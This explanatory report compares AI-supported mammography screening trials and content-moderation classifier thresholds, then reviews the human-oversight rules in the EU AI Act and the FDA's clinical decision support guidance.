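MASAI, a trial in Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or ordinary double reading. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the AI also marked suspicious findings on the images. Earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found with AI support, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

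*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Their rate is the best available measure of what a screening procedure misses, and PRAIM has not yet reported it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026).

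That is about 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not worse. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of the additional cancers found with AI support would not otherwise have come to light before the next screening. Together, these figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without, a difference of about 80, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following interval. Some of the additional cancers may be dangerous tumours caught early, and others may be tumours that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should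 help to distinguish them.

### Where the gains came from

| | PRAIM | Córdoba | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the comparison worked | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Both procedures for every woman | Random assignment |
| Who read low-risk images | Two radiologists, with a "normal" tag | Nobody | One radiologist |
| Help with other images | Alert after a radiologist passed a highly suspicious one | AI support for two radiologists | Marks on suspicious findings |
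| Change in cancers found at screening | +18% | +15% | +29% |
| Change in false alarms or recalls | Recalls −2.5% (may be chance) | Recalls +15% | Specificity unchanged |
| Change in reading work | Not measured | −64% | −44% |

Referral reduced the workload in Córdoba and MASAI, because the machine's score determined how many people read each image. The reduction does not show that people checked doubtful images more carefully.

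Radiologists must have found the additional cancers in the images they did read, so fewer readings cannot directly explain the gain. In Córdoba, the workload fell by 62% for ordinary digital mammograms and 66% for tomosynthesis, a type of X-ray that shows the breast in layers. But detection and recalls rose only for the ordinary mammograms and stayed stable for tomosynthesis. If saving time had made radiologists more attentive, detection should have risen for both. AI support more likely helped them see tumours that ordinary mammograms show less clearly, although Córdoba did not assign the type of X-ray at random for this purpose.

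Of the three studies, only PRAIM reports how many cancers were found after a particular flag. The 204 cancers found after alerts amount to 0.78 per 1,000 women, compared with an adjusted gain in detection of 1.0 per 1,000. For invasive cancers, detections after alerts came to 0.54 per 1,000, more than the entire adjusted gain of 0.4. For ductal carcinoma in situ, they came to 0.23, compared with an adjusted gain of 0.6. Comparing raw counts with adjusted rates is rough, but it suggests that alerts produced most of the benefit for invasive cancers.

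Those alerts worked by giving radiologists a confident second opinion, without flagging any output as uncertain. None of the three studies compared the same AI output with and without a warning of uncertainty, so their gains are not evidence that such warnings improve decisions.

### Keeping thresholds up to date

A threshold that works at one site may not work at another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service, where it processed 9,266 current cases without influencing anyone's care. The cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

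Running a system silently before it affects patients is a useful precaution. PRAIM's developers monitored predictions throughout the study, during which they updated the software ten times and the AI models three times. Any such update can change what a score means, so a threshold set for the old model must be checked again.

### Content filters

Online platforms and chatbot providers use classifiers to detect hate speech, threats, sexual material and other harmful content. In 2025 the documentation of several large providers described a separate score for each category of harm:

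- OpenAI's moderation service returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category, along with a yes-or-no decision.
- Google's Gemini interface rated the probability of harm in each category as negligible, low, medium or high, and let developers choose the level at which to block it.
- Microsoft's Azure service rated severity instead of probability, and customers could set a different limit for each category.

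Probability and severity are easy to confuse. A text that is almost certainly a mild insult can get a higher probability score than one that may be a serious threat, even though the threat would do more harm. A lower threshold for threats corrects for the average difference in severity between the categories, much as the cost formula does. It can't correct for differences within a category, so a system that blocks by probability alone will treat a vague threat and a detailed one alike if it gives both the same score.

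Amazon's documentation described how a customer could choose a label and send an image to human reviewers whenever the confidence for that label fell between two limits. Customers could also send reviewers a random sample of all images, which is sensible because reviewing only the images within those limits would miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

Thresholds in this field also need maintenance. OpenAI warned customers who set their own thresholds that they might have to recalibrate them when it updated the model. The benchmark tests showed that safety filters can be badly calibrated even before any update.

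YouTube changed its thresholds in 2020, when the pandemic left it with fewer human reviewers. It let automated systems remove more videos without review, and for violent extremism and child safety it deliberately accepted more wrong removals to catch more harmful material. According to YouTube, removals in these areas more than tripled. Across the site, the share of appeals that led to a video being restored rose from 25% to 50%.

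The higher rate suggests that human review had prevented many wrong removals. But it doesn't measure the reviewers' accuracy, because people who appeal are more likely to have been treated unfairly than those who don't. It also doesn't count harmful videos that reviewers left online.

Public information about reviewers' accuracy is limited. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but not of their human reviewers. Judging whether a review band helps requires knowing how often reviewers are right on borderline items in each category, and whether they do worse when they can see the machine's label. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough, since reviewers might be reliable on nudity but much less so on veiled threats.

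### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act names automation bias explicitly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do,
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard or reverse it, and
- stop the system.

Article 14 does not require a system to show its confidence in an output. Other articles require the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, but that can be a fixed figure for the whole system. Such a figure was less useful than a confidence level for each case in both the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues and the icing simulator.

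The duty to keep users aware of automation bias may not achieve much either if providers fulfil it with a general warning. Vicente and Matute could not reliably reduce errors that way. Providers could do better by showing confidence for each output, which would be a reasonable way to help users interpret it, but the law leaves that choice to them.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every output. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A result of "no match" needs no confirmation. This is a rare example of a law that requires more checking for one label than for the other. It protects people from false accusations but doesn't help catch missed matches.

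Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, and
- 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already covers.

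The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the later date applies to AI-enabled medical devices. Lawmakers had considered removing these devices from the high-risk rules but kept them in the final text.

Two provisions could still weaken Article 14 for mammography systems. The amended act allows the European Commission to limit several requirements, including those of Article 14, where existing product law gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The act also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For a product like PRAIM's,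 which had ten updates in under two years, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

Organisations that provide or use AI must already take measures to develop their staff's understanding of it, though the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Training could cover what a missing tag means or how often a "normal" output is wrong, but the law does not require either.

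Content filters as such are not on the act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 generally does not cover them. Since 2 December 2026, however, the act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual material of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system could easily produce such material, its provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards, but it sets no threshold for these filters and does not require them to refer doubtful cases to a person.

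### US guidance on decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments.
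2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A mammography classifier does not meet the first criterion, so it is a device regardless of how it displays its confidence. The guidance does not specify what devices must show, so it has little direct effect on systems like those in PRAIM or MASAI.

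Automation bias matters mainly for the fourth criterion. The FDA states that the bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions fails this criterion. For instance, a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours counts as a device, while the FDA may not enforce its requirements for one that predicts longer-term risk. The experimental evidence on time pressure is less consistent than the FDA implies, but it still makes sense to require more oversight of urgent decisions because there is less time to correct a mistake.

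Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, note in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency used to be part of the third criterion as well. The January version includes it only under the fourth.

The guidance does not require software to show a confidence score. It recommends giving professionals relevant information about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. This may sometimes be more useful than a score, because a doctor who learns that a laboratory result is missing can order the test, whereas a confidence of 62% doesn't show what to check. But a warning about missing data won't identify cases in which the data are complete and fit two diagnoses equally well.

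In any case, these are recommendations. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods that allow an independent review.

The FDA's policy on single answers comes closer to a confidence threshold. Software that gives one specific diagnosis normally fails the third criterion, while software that lists options can meet it. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that usually lists several possible diagnoses but may give just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

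This resembles a prediction set with a single label, but the FDA does not specify how unlikely the alternatives must be, or whether a dangerous diagnosis should stay on the list at a lower probability than a harmless one. If a developer applied the same cut-off to every diagnosis, the list could leave out both heartburn and a heart attack when each had a 3% probability.
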